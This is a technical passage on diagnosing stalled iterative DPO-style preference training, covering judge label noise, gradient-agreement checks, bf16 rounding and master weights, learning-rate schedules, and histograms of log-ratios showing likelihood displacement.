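The criticism holds when the two texts in a pair are identical, but not when only their distributions match. In the example above, moving away from 80% in either direction would raise the average loss, because the loss is convex and the opposing pairs are equally common. SPIN therefore has a slight pull back toward the data at its fixed point. A finite dataset won't balance the opposing pairs exactly, though, and the model can fit the remaining imbalance as if it were a real difference, which could also make rounds unstable.

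T-SPIN adds a second comparison, in which the current model's answer is preferred to the initial model's. It also drops the reference model and compares log-probabilities directly. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B on 50,000 demonstrations and averaged its scores over ten tests.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
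| T-SPIN without the added comparison | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

The added comparison improves results by about 1.7 points by the last round. Nearly half of that gain comes from one test, IFEval, where the score was 31.1 with the comparison and 23.2 without it.

Because the gradient never vanishes, the comparison with the initial model would keep pushing the model away from its starting point even after it matched the demonstrations, and so past the target. Dropping the reference model also changes where training settles. In the example, A and B are equally likely to be the preferred answer once the model matches the data. Without a reference model, the loss from the original comparison is then lowest when the model gives A and B equal probability, which would pull it from 80% back toward 50%. Runs of a few rounds may stop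 well before this matters, but a strong gradient late in a T-SPIN run is no evidence that the model still has something to learn from the demonstrations.

The same experiments show that SPIN's training reward, which is β times the log-ratio, can rank two responses differently from the model's own probabilities. For nearly half of the samples in the second round, the demonstration had the higher reward, making the margin positive, but the model still gave its own answer the higher log-likelihood. Wang and colleagues treat this as a flaw in SPIN, though some of it is to be expected, since a model usually gives its own samples a high probability.

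### Similar pairs can still teach

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much pairs change when a model writes both responses itself. They compared responses from Mistral-7B with those in UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses come from many models.

| Source of the pair | Sentence similarity | Log-probability per token, chosen | Log-probability per token, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
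| Other models (UltraFeedback) | 0.64 | −1.140 | −1.927 |
| The model itself | 0.86 | −0.268 | −0.271 |

The self-written pairs made better training data, even though their responses were more alike and the model assigned almost equal probability to both. With a small reward model, PairRM, ranking the responses in both conditions, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.2% for self-written pairs and 16.4% for the others. Length explains part of this gap, as average answers grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and the length-corrected rates were 23.7% and 20.8%. Pairs with a similarity of 0.86 still differed enough for the model to learn from them.

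The reward model has difficulty ranking similar responses, and Shen and colleagues hypothesise that forcing the model to separate them produces too large a gradient. This is compatible with the vanishing-gradient account. DPO starts near-ties and clear-cut pairs at the same weight of one half, so a near-tie can have a smaller gradient than a clear-cut pair but still a larger one than its doubtful label justifies. Neither paper measured gradients directly, so how often each problem occurs is an open question.

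The AIPO loss changes the starting weight from one half to σ(αβ × s_ref), where s_ref is the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a pair starts at 0.73 if the reference model favours the chosen response by 20 units and at 0.27 if it favours the rejected response by 20. The loss therefore gives less weight to labels that contradict the model, which helps if those labels are mostly mistakes but also slows the correction of the model's own errors.

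### When the label is close to a coin flip

A judge can look reliable overall and still be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference labels across all responses, but only 0.27 within a prompt. Most of the variation in both the scores and the labels was between prompts, and preference training can't use that variation because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

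The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of comparisons within a prompt were ties, compared with 16% under the reference labels. When neither the judge nor the reference labels gave a tie, they agreed 67.6% of the time. Choosing the response the judge scored highest of the four captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice. The study involved no training, but a DPO run that used such scores would train on the same weak labels.

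At zero margin, a correct label gives an update of +(β/2)G and a wrong one gives −(β/2)G, where G is the difference between the two responses' gradients. If the label is right with probability p, the average update is (β/2)(2p − 1)G. As p falls toward 1/2, this average shrinks to zero, but each pair's gradient stays the same size.

For simplicity, the table assumes that the model would learn the same thing from every pair if all the labels were correct. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for the average update to be twice as large as its noise.

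| Probability that the label is right | Average update, as a share of one pair's update | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 7 |
| 67.6% (judge's ties discarded) | 35% | 28 |
| 55.2% (judge's ties broken at random) | 10% | about 370 |
| 50% | 0% | no number is enough |

The two middle rows use Landesberg's figures. Discarding ties removes two thirds of the comparisons, so getting 28 usable pairs takes about 84 comparisons, which is still far fewer than 370.

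Training logs usually record the gradient norm of a whole batch, which hardly distinguishes these situations. With random labels and batches of 16, the average gradient is typically a quarter as large as a single pair's, because random errors shrink only with the square root of the batch size. With labels that are right 67.6% of the time, it is about 42% as large. A developer who sees a steady, nonzero norm can't tell whether the batches are moving the model in the same direction or in different ones. The loss is no better a guide, because the model can lower it by memorising random labels over repeated passes.

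### Checking whether two halves of a batch agree

A more informative test compares the gradients of two separate sets of pairs. Before the first update of a round, the developer randomly splits several hundred new pairs into halves, keeping all pairs for the same prompt together. The developer then computes the average gradient of each half and the cosine between the two averages.

Each average gradient is a shared signal plus noise. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average only the signal contributes to the dot product of the two gradients. If the signal and the noise are equally large, the cosine is about 0.5. If the labels are random, the cosine is close to zero, however large the gradients are. A low value may just mean that the sample is too small, so the test is worth repeating with more pairs before concluding that the signal is gone.

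Random relabelling provides a baseline for the cosine. At zero margin, swapping a pair's chosen and rejected responses exactly reverses its gradient, so swapping them in a random half of the pairs removes the signal but keeps the noise. Repeating this several times shows how large a cosine can arise by chance. If the cosine with the real labels is no larger, the pairs have no detectable common direction.

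The test separates the two problems when combined with the gradient norm of individual pairs. Small individual gradients at a weight of one half are a sign of near-identical responses. Individual gradients of ordinary size with a cosine near zero are a sign of unreliable labels, or of pairs that teach unrelated things. If the cosine is clearly positive, the pairs push the model in a consistent direction, but not necessarily a good one. For example, a judge that always favours the longer answer would also produce gradients that agree strongly.

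### The share of prompts that yield a valid pair

Many pipelines, including Temporal Self-Rewarding, keep a pair only if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. The share of prompts that yield a pair is easy to record, and a fall from one round to the next is an early sign that usable differences are running out. The number of pairs can't replace this measure because it also depends on how many prompts the developer used.

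The share of prompts that yield a pair is comparable between rounds only if the number of samples per prompt stays the same. With an exact checker, a prompt yields a pair when its samples include at least one correct and one incorrect answer. For k independent samples and a success rate q, the probability of this is 1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields a pair 34% of the time with 4 samples and 96% of the time with 30. At a 99% success rate, the figures are 4% and 26%. A falling share can therefore be a good sign, because the model may now solve its prompts too reliably to produce pairs and need harder ones.

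With an LLM judge, the share of pairs that pass the filter can stay high after the labels have become worthless. Suppose four responses are equally good, and the judge's scores for each vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging three scores per response, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces the standard deviation to 0.58. The highest and lowest of the four averages will still differ by about 1.2 points by chance, and the prompt will pass the filter. Picking the extremes creates this gap, so the selected pair should be scored again, by either the same judge or a second one. The share of pairs that keep the same label after rescoring is a better measure of usable data than the share that pass the filter.

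Landesberg's results show that removing ties does not necessarily improve labels. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the choice rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Adjusting the scores for response length also broke ties, but agreement with the reference labels about which response was better fell by 3.7 points.

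The discarded prompts are worth rechecking before a developer concludes that the model's answers no longer differ. When the same judge compared two responses side by side instead of scoring them separately, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. On pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference labels did not, the side-by-side choice was right 78.5% of the time, so the scores had hidden real differences. Side-by-side comparison isn't always better, though. In a small test with 40 prompts and four responses each, comparing every pair recovered 68.6% of the possible improvement, while separate scores recovered 79.8%. But comparing responses side by side on a sample of discarded prompts takes little compute. If the judge keeps choosing the same response when the order is reversed, the model is still producing differences and the scoring method is missing them.

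## Updates lost or disguised by the optimizer and number format

A preference pair with a correct label, a clear difference between its responses and a loss weight of one half can still leave the model unchanged. The optimizer turns the loss gradient into a step, and the computer then stores the new weights. Either stage can lose the update or change its size, and better preference data won't fix either problem.

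### The dead zone at small β

Developers often choose a small β to let the model move further from the reference model, but a small β also weakens the gradient. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov describes this with a stopping tolerance τ, the gradient size below which updates make no noticeable difference. The gradient with respect to the margin is βσ(−βΔ), which starts at its maximum of β/2. If β is at most 2τ, the gradient never exceeds the tolerance, so training does not noticeably change the model.

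For a larger β, the margin grows until βσ(−βΔ) = τ, which happens at

Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

This margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ, so a model doesn't always travel farther as β gets smaller. Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a fixed peak learning rate. The table shows some of the runs, and its last column is the mean margin times β.

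| β | KL per token from the reference | Mean margin Δ on held-out pairs | Scaled margin βΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 | 3.0 |

The fitted tolerance is about 0.0006, which puts the edge of the dead zone near β = 0.0012. The edge is gradual, since the run at β = 0.001 still moved somewhat. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs, so the good fit is a consistency check rather than a successful prediction. The scaled margin, often logged as the reward margin, is highest for the run that moved least.

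In this theory τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. With SGD at a hundredth of the learning rate, the dead zone would reach β = 0.12 and include the common setting of 0.1. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, largely removes the problem because its rescaling of the gradients cancels β, unless β is so small that the gradients become comparable to ε, a constant of about 10⁻⁸ that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. In Kruzhilov's Adam runs, models with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference, while one with β = 0.001 learned. A dead zone is therefore unlikely to explain a stalled Adam run at β = 0.1.

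The developer can repeat the first few hundred steps with the same β and pairs but ten times the learning rate. If the unscaled margin Δ on held-out pairs now grows, the original updates were too small.

### Equal losses can hide different models

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. A margin of 50 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 25 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.474, although the first model has moved twice as far in log-probability. Kruzhilov produced such cases in real training by doubling β and halving the learning rate:

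| Dataset | β | Final validation loss | KL per token from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.5210 | 0.814 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.02 | 0.5219 | 0.278 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.05 | 0.5826 | 0.0851 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.1 | 0.5847 | 0.0083 |

The KL divergence differed about threefold on UltraFeedback and tenfold on HelpSteer3. The two UltraFeedback models also differed by about 14 points in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The losses don't always coincide, and on a third dataset, HH-RLHF, they differed by up to 0.03 early in training.

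Subtracting log 2 from the loss and dividing by β fixes this without changing which model is best. The two UltraFeedback losses then become −17.2 and −8.6, which are clearly different. Developers need this correction whenever β changes between rounds, as it did before the last round of the original SPIN experiments, because the raw losses before and after the change are on different scales.

### How rounding cancels an update

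Many training runs store weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that takes half the memory of the 32-bit format, fp32. The bf16 format has only 128 evenly spaced numbers between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighboring numbers doubles at each power of two as weights get larger.

A weight of 0.02 is stored in bfloat16 as 0.0200195, and the next value up is 0.0201416, a gap of about 0.000122. An update has to cover at least half that gap, about 0.000061, to change the stored weight. An Adam step is about the size of the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷ it is about 122 times too small. The result rounds back to 0.0200195 and the next step starts again from there, so even a million steps in the same direction would leave the weight unchanged.

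In bfloat16, half the gap between a weight and the next representable value is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, and rounding to the nearest value discards any update smaller than that. Steps the size of the learning rate therefore can't change weights larger than about 256 to 512 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, that limit is between 0.00013 and 0.00026, and most weights in a language model are larger.

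Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the effect in supervised fine-tuning and DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The share of weights too large to move was 99% at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, about 90% at 5×10⁻⁶ and 36–46% at 5×10⁻⁵. At the two lower rates, the same training with an fp32 copy of the weights moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far. The experiments measured how far the model moved, so they don't show how much the rounding reduced answer quality.

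The limit usually understates how many updates are lost, because most Adam steps are smaller than the learning rate. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) trained robot-control models on demonstrations. Steps as large as the learning rate, 10⁻⁴, would have left 12% of the weights unchanged, but rounding actually erased 79% to 99% of the updates.

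Lowering the learning rate, a common response to an unstable run, makes bf16 rounding discard a larger share of each update's effect. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) uses the gradient to estimate the loss reduction from the stored update, then divides it by the same estimate for the unrounded update. This ratio is 1 with fp32 weights. With bf16 rounding in supervised fine-tuning, it grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate before levelling off. Below the point where it levels off, halving the learning rate cuts the progress per step to about a quarter instead of a half. The same calculation works for a DPO batch and gives a direct estimate of how much learning survives the rounding.

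A falling loss doesn't rule out the fault. In one of Singh's comparisons, a robot model with most of its weights in bf16 reached a training loss of 0.25 and completed 5.1% of its tasks. With fp32 weights, the loss was 0.19 and the model completed 80.9%.

### Finding out whether a master copy exists

The standard protection is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, which the optimizer updates while the model computes in bf16. Developers can lose this copy without noticing. If they load a model in bf16 and then turn on mixed precision, some software computes in bf16 as intended but also applies the updates directly to the bf16 weights.

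Whether the loss falls can also depend on the training framework. *A Hugging Face Accelerate Story of Multiple Backends* (2024) describes a Mistral-7B model, loaded in bf16, whose loss fell under DeepSpeed but not under PyTorch's FSDP. Hugging Face's *Accelerate documentation* explains that the two frameworks prepare and store parameters in different number formats. But DeepSpeed doesn't always keep a master copy in fp32. PyTorch's *Enhancing multimodal training and memory efficiency with deepspeed* describes settings that keep the master weights in bf16 as well, which cut peak memory from 31.4 to 18.9 GB in one test.

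The quickest check is to print the number format of every trainable weight when the program builds the optimizer. If any are in bf16, the developer needs to find out whether the optimizer keeps its own fp32 copy. This check has to be done on the running program, because reading the code can miss the problem. Singh read one robotics codebase and judged it safe, then found at runtime that it kept 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights in bf16 with no fp32 copy.

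A second check is to save the weights the optimizer updates, take one step, and count how many are exactly the same afterwards. With fp32 weights, at most 0.2% stayed the same in Singh's runs of one model.

Comparing two saved checkpoints is less reliable, because saving in bf16 rounds the weights even if training used a master copy. When Shiromani repeated a published DPO stage with fp32 weights and rounded the result to bf16, 48% of the weights were identical to their starting values. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 36–92% of weights unchanged in published checkpoints of models that had clearly learned through reinforcement learning. They argue that rounding alone can't explain this, since training also concentrates its larger changes in particular parts of the network.

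### A moving optimizer and a lagging generator

With a master copy, small updates add up. The weight in the example above crosses the midpoint after 122 steps in the same direction. But the model that writes responses is often a bf16 copy of the master, and its weight stays the same until the master crosses that midpoint.

Most measurements of this lag come from reinforcement learning, where the generator usually gets new weights after every step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the bf16 weights didn't change between steps, although about 99% had nonzero gradients. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) estimates that the generator lagged the optimizer by 50 to 150 steps in Qwen3-1.7B. In one test, a single step raised an fp32 generator's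 accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 generator stayed at 19% for three steps.

Common monitoring tools miss this because they compare the trainer's token probabilities with the generator's. The trainer also rounds the master weights to bf16 before computing, so both sets of probabilities come from the same rounded weights. In Gao and Gao's runs, the two sets differed by an average of about 0.01 in log-probability per token. The difference between the unrounded master weights and the generator grew to between 0.10 and 0.45.

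The lag delays learning more often than it stops it. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), bf16 runs started slower than runs in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing. They usually caught up on competition mathematics. By the end of the first iteration, 9.2% of weights had changed in fp16 and 1.2% in bf16. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct, closed the speed gap.

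Gao and Gao used stochastic rounding and computed the loss on the generator's own weights. On one set of logic puzzles, final accuracy averaged 57%, against 33% under ordinary rounding, although results varied widely between runs. Most gains on standard math and coding tests were a few points or less. On one task ordinary rounding did better, 66.8% against 52.3%, apparently because the lag kept the model from settling too early on short answers without reasoning.

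Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which a different precision fault kept the model from learning even a trivial reward for short answers. Small numerical differences between trainer and generator triggered the algorithm's limit on large updates. DPO has no such limit, so this failure doesn't apply directly to it.

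Iterative DPO usually updates the generator's weights once per round, so a lag matters most when rounds are short. Over 248 updates at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, a weight of 0.02 can move by about one bf16 gap if every step goes in the same direction, and by much less if the steps partly cancel. If the next round starts from the saved bf16 model instead of the master weights, it loses any movement that didn't reach the midpoint between two bf16 values, and this can happen every round. The closest DPO measurement suggests the damage is small in a longer stage. Shiromani's repeated DPO stage had 2,955 steps, and rounding its result changed the model's leverage by only 3%. Leverage is how much a weight change alters the model's outputs compared with a random change of the same size.

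A developer can check directly by scoring the same held-out responses with the fp32 master and the bf16 generator and comparing the log-probabilities. The master must compute in fp32, because automatic mixed precision would round it and make the two agree. Their task scores are also worth comparing, since in one of Gao and Gao's runs the generator solved 59.8% of a set of coding problems and the master only 9.1%. A developer who evaluates one copy and starts the next round from the other may be measuring the wrong model.

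### Learning-rate decay within a round

Many training recipes raise the learning rate briefly at the start of a round and then lower it almost to zero. Under the common cosine schedule, ignoring the warmup, the last quarter of the steps contributes only 2.5% of the sum of all learning rates, and the last tenth about 0.16%. Progress will look flat during these steps even if the model could still learn much from the pairs. The next round starts at a high rate again, so a run can show a burst of progress followed by a plateau in every round.

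*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows how much the learning-rate schedule can shape a loss curve. The loss improved more slowly toward the end of a cosine schedule, but under a schedule that held the rate constant and then lowered it, the loss fell much faster as soon as the decay began.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss to a river valley with steep sides. At a high learning rate, the model moves quickly downstream but bounces between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high. Lowering the rate lets the model settle near the river, and the loss then falls to reflect progress it had already made. A flat loss at a constant high rate can therefore hide learning, while a flat loss at a very low rate may mean that the model has almost stopped moving. This account comes from pretraining and theory, so applying it to DPO is an extrapolation.

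Lowering the learning rate too early can delay convergence. In a simple theoretical model, *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) compares three runs that lowered the rate at different points but at similar loss values. They took drastically different amounts of time to converge, so the current loss was a poor guide to when to lower the rate.

Rounding makes the problem worse as the decay shrinks the steps. The master weights take longer to cross each midpoint between representable values, and Gao and Gao note that the generator can stop changing while the optimizer is still making updates. Without a master copy, more and more weights stop changing for good because their updates are rounded away.

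A simple check is to plot the held-out margin against the running total of the learning rate instead of the step number. If the curve no longer flattens, the schedule probably caused the plateau. A stronger test continues training from the end of the round, raising the learning rate to its earlier peak and lowering it again. It uses fresh pairs from the same iterate so that saturation on the old pairs doesn't confuse the result. The test should compare the two endpoints, because a higher rate can temporarily make the scores worse.

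### Full-sized steps from a noisy gradient

Adam can also make a run look active when it has little left to learn. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, then moves the weight by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε).

If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, Adam's m and √v eventually shrink by the same factor, so their ratio recovers and the step returns to its earlier size. This helps if the small gradients point in similar directions, but if they are mostly noise, Adam amplifies the noise.

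If the gradient for one weight is purely random, with an average of zero, Adam still moves the weight by roughly a quarter of the learning rate at each step, because m is typically about 0.23 times √v at Adam's usual settings. A perfectly consistent gradient would move it by the full learning rate. Over 248 steps at a constant learning rate, the random gradient typically carries the weight about 16 learning rates from its start, compared with 248 for the consistent one. Across billions of weights, these random movements can add up to a measurable distance from the reference model.

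Growing weight changes, or a growing KL divergence from the reference, therefore don't prove learning. Shiromani's leverage helps a little. Over long stretches of pretraining it was close to 1 on ordinary prose, so the accumulated change affected the outputs no more than a random one would. For published DPO stages it ranged from 378 to 22,570. But high leverage doesn't prove learning either, because over a few steps gradient noise also concentrates in directions that strongly affect the outputs.

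A better test is to train a second copy from the same iterate with the same optimizer, schedule and number of steps, but with half the labels swapped at random, as in the earlier gradient test. The developer then compares the two models' margins on held-out pairs with their original labels. If training on the real labels raises the margin no more than training on the scrambled ones, the model has learned nothing measurable about the preferences, however far its weights have moved.

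## What histograms of log-ratios reveal

A training log usually reduces each batch to one average margin. A histogram of every pair's margin shows how many pairs have moved and how far, and separate histograms of the chosen and rejected log-ratios show which of the two changed. The plots can distinguish stalls that have the same average margin, but nearly every shape has more than one possible cause.

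### Building the plots

Each pair's log-ratios and margin come from four log-probabilities, those of both responses under both the trained model and the reference model. DPO code already computes all of these values. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes both scaled log-ratios for every pair in a batch, but returns only the average loss and the share of pairs with a positive margin.

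It is better to score the same pairs at several checkpoints than to rely on values saved during training, because the weights change from one batch to the next. The checkpoints could be before the first update and after a tenth, a half and all of the round. The first one also tests the code. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that every margin must be zero there if the round starts from the reference model. Any spread then means that the code is loading or scoring the two models differently.

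Three sets of a few hundred pairs each are worth plotting:

- pairs the model trained on in this round
- held-out pairs, which the same iterate wrote and the same judge labelled, but for prompts that training never used
- fresh pairs, which the current checkpoint writes for the held-out prompts and the same judge labels

All three need the same reference model.

### Three histograms with the same mean

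Suppose 100 pairs have an average margin of 20, with β = 0.1. At least three very different histograms fit that description.

| Pattern | Margins | Mean | Median | Average loss weight | Pairs with a weight below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | 100 pairs at 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| A few extreme pairs | 95 pairs at 5, 5 pairs at 305 | 20 | 5 | 0.36 | 5 |
| Fitted and untouched pairs | 50 pairs at 0, 50 pairs at 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.26 | 50 |

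With the uniform shift, the model has learned something from every pair. With the extreme pairs, it has learned little from most of the data, and removing five pairs would cut the mean to 5. With the split, it has nearly finished learning from half the pairs and hasn't started on the other half. Reporting the median as well as the mean exposes the extreme pairs but not the split.

### Spikes, tails and humps

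A spike at zero means that most margins have not moved. The updates may be too small to change the weights, the two responses in each pair may be nearly identical, or the labels may contradict one another. The spike may also be harmless, if the developer has just refreshed the reference model. The log-ratios of the individual responses help narrow down the cause. If they are also zero, the model's probabilities for these responses have hardly changed. If both log-ratios in a pair have moved by the same amount, the model has changed without learning to separate the two responses.

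*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) gives an example of a margin that stayed near zero because of the labels. Qwen3-1.7B-Base judged solutions to grade-school math problems, and training on its labels left the average margin almost flat. With labels from the much larger Qwen3-30B, the margin grew steadily. The two judges' rankings of solutions to the same problem had an average correlation of −0.20. The smaller judge's labels probably followed no pattern that the model could learn. Disagreement with the larger judge can't fully explain the flat margin, because the margin measures agreement with the training labels, and a model can learn consistent mistakes.

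A long right tail suggests that the model has fitted some pairs far beyond what the loss requires, perhaps by memorising them, but it may also just reflect long responses. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so an average difference of 0.1 per token gives a margin of 5 for 50-token responses and 100 for 1,000-token ones. Plotting margin against length distinguishes these two explanations. The developer may also have forgotten to subtract the reference values. *ξ-DPO* (2026) found wide, roughly symmetric gaps between chosen and rejected responses before any training, and the spread depended on the dataset. The cutoff that kept 99.9% of pairs was twice as high for its Llama 3 data as for its Mistral data.

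Two humps, one near zero and one far to the right, suggest a split between untouched and fitted pairs. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, found evidence of such a split by adding up each pair's loss weight over training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs held 12% of the total weight after one epoch and 52% after three, because a small group kept its weight while the rest were losing theirs.

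But two humps also appear when the data contain two kinds of pairs. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 378 pairs that differed in style and detail and 171 that differed only in which software tool the answer called. The average scaled margin, computed per token, ended at 8.1 for the style pairs and 4.9 for the tool pairs. Colouring the histogram by each pair's source would reveal this mixture. Colouring by round also helps when the reference is fixed, since reused pairs keep their old margins.

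### When both responses become less probable

The margin grows whenever the rejected response's log-probability falls faster than the chosen one's, so it can grow while both responses become less probable. Sasaki and Sato recorded an extreme case of this when they trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on 100 preference pairs for 1,000 epochs and averaged the log-probabilities over the pairs.

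| Epoch | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities includes any preference the reference model already had, so it differs from the margin. Relative to epoch 1, the chosen log-ratio ended at about −61 and the rejected one at −178, for a margin of 117. Fitting the pairs had made the average chosen response about 10²⁶ times less probable. This would look like strong progress on a histogram of margins, but the separate histograms of chosen and rejected log-ratios would both have moved far to the left.

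This fall in the chosen response is called likelihood displacement, a term from *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how it arises. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small DPO step on the pair,

change in chosen log-probability ∝ ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r

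change in rejected log-probability ∝ g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖².

If the chosen response's gradient has length 2, the rejected response's has length 4, and their dot product is 6, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 6 = −2 units and the rejected one by 6 − 16 = −10. The margin grows by 8 even though both responses become less probable. If the chosen gradient is longer, both can become more probable. The researchers saw both patterns on evaluation pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, but the rejected gradient was often longer, which lowers both probabilities.

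The consequences depend on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The problem came mainly from pairs whose responses had similar internal representations, and filtering out those pairs prevented it. Mathematics is also vulnerable, according to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), because only a few responses to a problem are correct.

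The loss does not control where this probability goes. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show that the loss can approach its minimum by suppressing the rejected response alone, whatever happens to the chosen one. In their run with a small Qwen model, both responses became less likely, and they infer that the probability moved to responses outside the pairs. The amount freed directly is negligible, since a response with a log-probability of −247 has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, and losing it altogether changes nothing a user would see. The fall matters if it also makes many similar responses less likely.

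The developer can check for this by scoring other responses too. Mouiche and Bahi did so with Pythia-410M, comparing changes in log-probability under several training methods:

| Method | Change in margin | Change in chosen | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO had the largest margin and suppressed unrelated responses the most. IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same margin, but IPO lowered the log-probability of unrelated responses more than five times as much as Gate-DPO did. A small margin may therefore mean that the model has preserved more of its other responses, not that it has learned less.

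Some drift to the left is unavoidable. In a round with a refreshed reference, the reference model wrote the responses, so the average log-ratio over its samples is minus its KL divergence from the trained model. A divergence can't be negative, so any change to the model lowers this average. Suppose the divergence is 3 and each held-out pair consists of two random samples. The log-ratios then average -3 across all responses, so if the chosen ones gain 2 on average, the rejected ones must lose 8. A slightly negative average for the chosen responses is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

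### Chosen log-ratios over four epochs

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR with DPO and with their own loss, SquaredPO. After each of four epochs, they plotted a histogram of the chosen log-ratios for all 92,900 training pairs. Under DPO, many chosen responses had already lost a lot of probability after one epoch, and the histogram kept moving left. Under SquaredPO, the histogram stayed fairly stable and had no extreme left tail.

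Tracking individual responses across epochs revealed more than the histograms did. Of the chosen responses whose log-ratios fell in DPO's first epoch, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, the share was 4.21%. But for a small Qwen model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, only 36% kept falling.

SquaredPO replaces β with a separate value for each response:

effective β = β × π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x).

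If a chosen response's log-ratio drops to −3, its effective β becomes 20 times as large, which strengthens the pull back toward the reference. The same scaling limits how far the loss pushes rejected responses down. At the paper's β of 0.01, a pair with a chosen log-ratio of zero and a rejected one of −6 has a scaled difference of about 24 under SquaredPO, so its gradient is practically zero. Under DPO, the scaled difference is only 0.06, so the pair keeps almost its full weight.

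The stable histogram may therefore partly reflect training that stops early, and the win rates fit this reading. GPT-4 compared summaries from each trained model with those of the starting model:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse but barely improved on the starting model. The researchers chose settings that suit DPO and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so SquaredPO may be able to do better. After one epoch, the two methods scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2, although DPO had displaced the chosen responses much further. Displacement at that stage was an early sign of damage that had not yet happened.

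### Length, number format and the reference model

Histograms from different runs are often on different scales. Yuan's training used log-probabilities averaged over tokens and β = 0.5, so a margin of 7 means a difference of 14 per token. For two 100-token responses, the usual summed form would give a difference of 1,400. Dividing by length makes long and short responses comparable, but it can hide a change in one decisive token. If the log-probability of only the final number in a 200-token solution falls by 10, the average changes by 0.05. Plotting both the summed and averaged values avoids this problem.

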